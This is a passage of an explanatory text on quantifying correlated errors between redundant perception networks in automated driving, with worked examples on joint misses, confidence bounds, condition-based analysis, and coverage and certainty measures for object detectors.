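A developer who can't assume independence can still claim what tests show. The simplest evidence is a count of joint errors on a test set that neither network trained on. Suppose that in 1,000,000 separate encounters with pedestrians, A and B each miss 1,000, and 20 of those misses are joint. If their errors were independent, about one joint miss would be expected. Here B repeats 2% of A's misses, and ρ is about 0.019.

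The developer should claim less than this, because another test might have shown more joint misses. With 20 observed, the 95% upper limit is about 29 in a million, or about 1 in 34,000. That is still about 34 times better than one network, although independence would have suggested a thousandfold improvement. The claim covers only these two trained networks and the kind of driving in the test. After retraining either network, the developer has to count joint misses again, but can run the new version on stored images.

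Developers who have collected A's known misses can also test B on those cases alone. If B detects the pedestrian in all of 300 such cases, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it repeats fewer than 1% of A's misses. The cases must be a fair sample of A's misses, because a set of mostly easy daytime errors would make B look more independent than it is.

### Errors within hard conditions

An overall correlation doesn't show why the networks fail together. Testers can learn more by grouping the inputs by condition, as in this invented example with 100,000 pedestrians.

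| Condition | Pedestrians | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both, if independent within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rain at night | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 60 | 50 |
| All | 100,000 | 595 | 595 | 60 | not applicable |

Over all pedestrians, ρ is about 0.1, and only 3.5 joint misses would be expected if the networks' errors were independent. In rain at night, ρ is only about 0.02, so most of the overall correlation comes from the difficulty of that condition. Perfect independence within it would cut joint misses only from 60 to 50, so more separation between the networks would achieve little. If both networks halved their miss rate in rain at night, the joint misses expected under independence would fall from 50 to 12.5. If the table had shown 400 joint misses in that condition, a shared gap in the data or the labels would be a likely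 cause, and separation might help.

This works only if the groups are narrow enough, because mixing easy and impossible images raises the correlation, as in the confidence groups described earlier. When Gottschalk and colleagues penalized shared errors in training their letter networks, ρ fell to 0.07 in the least confident of those groups but stayed at 1.0 in the most confident.

### Coverage and certainty

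Nagao and Machida propose two measures for redundant object detectors, neither of which depends on how the system combines the detectors' outputs. An image's objects include the real ones and any phantoms that a detector reports.

coverage = 1 − the average, over images, of the share of objects that every detector gets wrong

certainty = 1 − the average, over images, of the share of objects that at least one detector gets wrong

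In their example, an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. An older version of the measures counts the whole image as wrong if any object in it is wrong, so both are zero.

Coverage and certainty are enough to calculate the correlation between two detectors' errors if one detector's error rate is also known. In Nagao and Machida's simulator tests, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, two detectors of different design, had an image-based coverage of 71.0% and certainty of 58.4%.

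1. Both detectors were wrong on 100% − 71.0% = 29.0% of images, and at least one was wrong on 100% − 58.4% = 41.6%.
2. These two figures add up to the sum of the detectors' error rates, 70.6%, because each shared error counts twice. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 31.1% of images, so RT-DETR was wrong on 39.5%.
3. Independent errors would coincide on 0.311 × 0.395, or 12.3% of images. The actual 29.0% gives ρ ≈ 0.74.

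The object-based measures for the same pair, 90.4% and 72.5%, give a ρ of only about 0.41. This value is approximate because phantoms from the second detector change the set of objects. The detectors are the same in both calculations, but a few objects that neither can find make many whole images wrong for both, which raises the image-based correlation. A safety argument that includes a correlation therefore also needs a definition of what counts as one failure.

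High coverage doesn't guarantee a good system either. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, 92.9%, of the pairs that Nagao and Machida tested. Yet keeping every detection from either detector gave a mean average precision of 0.551, lower than the 0.570 that FCOS reached alone. Coverage counts a phantom from one detector as an error that the other corrects, but the OR rule lets the phantom through. A car developer should therefore calculate the shared misses separately from the phantoms.

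Images with no objects and no phantoms count as free of errors, so adding pictures of empty roads to the test raises coverage without improving either detector. The average also gives an image with one missed pedestrian the same weight as an image with 20 missed cars. The simulator test had 2,000 images per camera, all from one virtual town. Even if two detectors had shared no errors on 2,000 unrelated images, that would only support a claim that they fail together on at most about 1 in 670 images.
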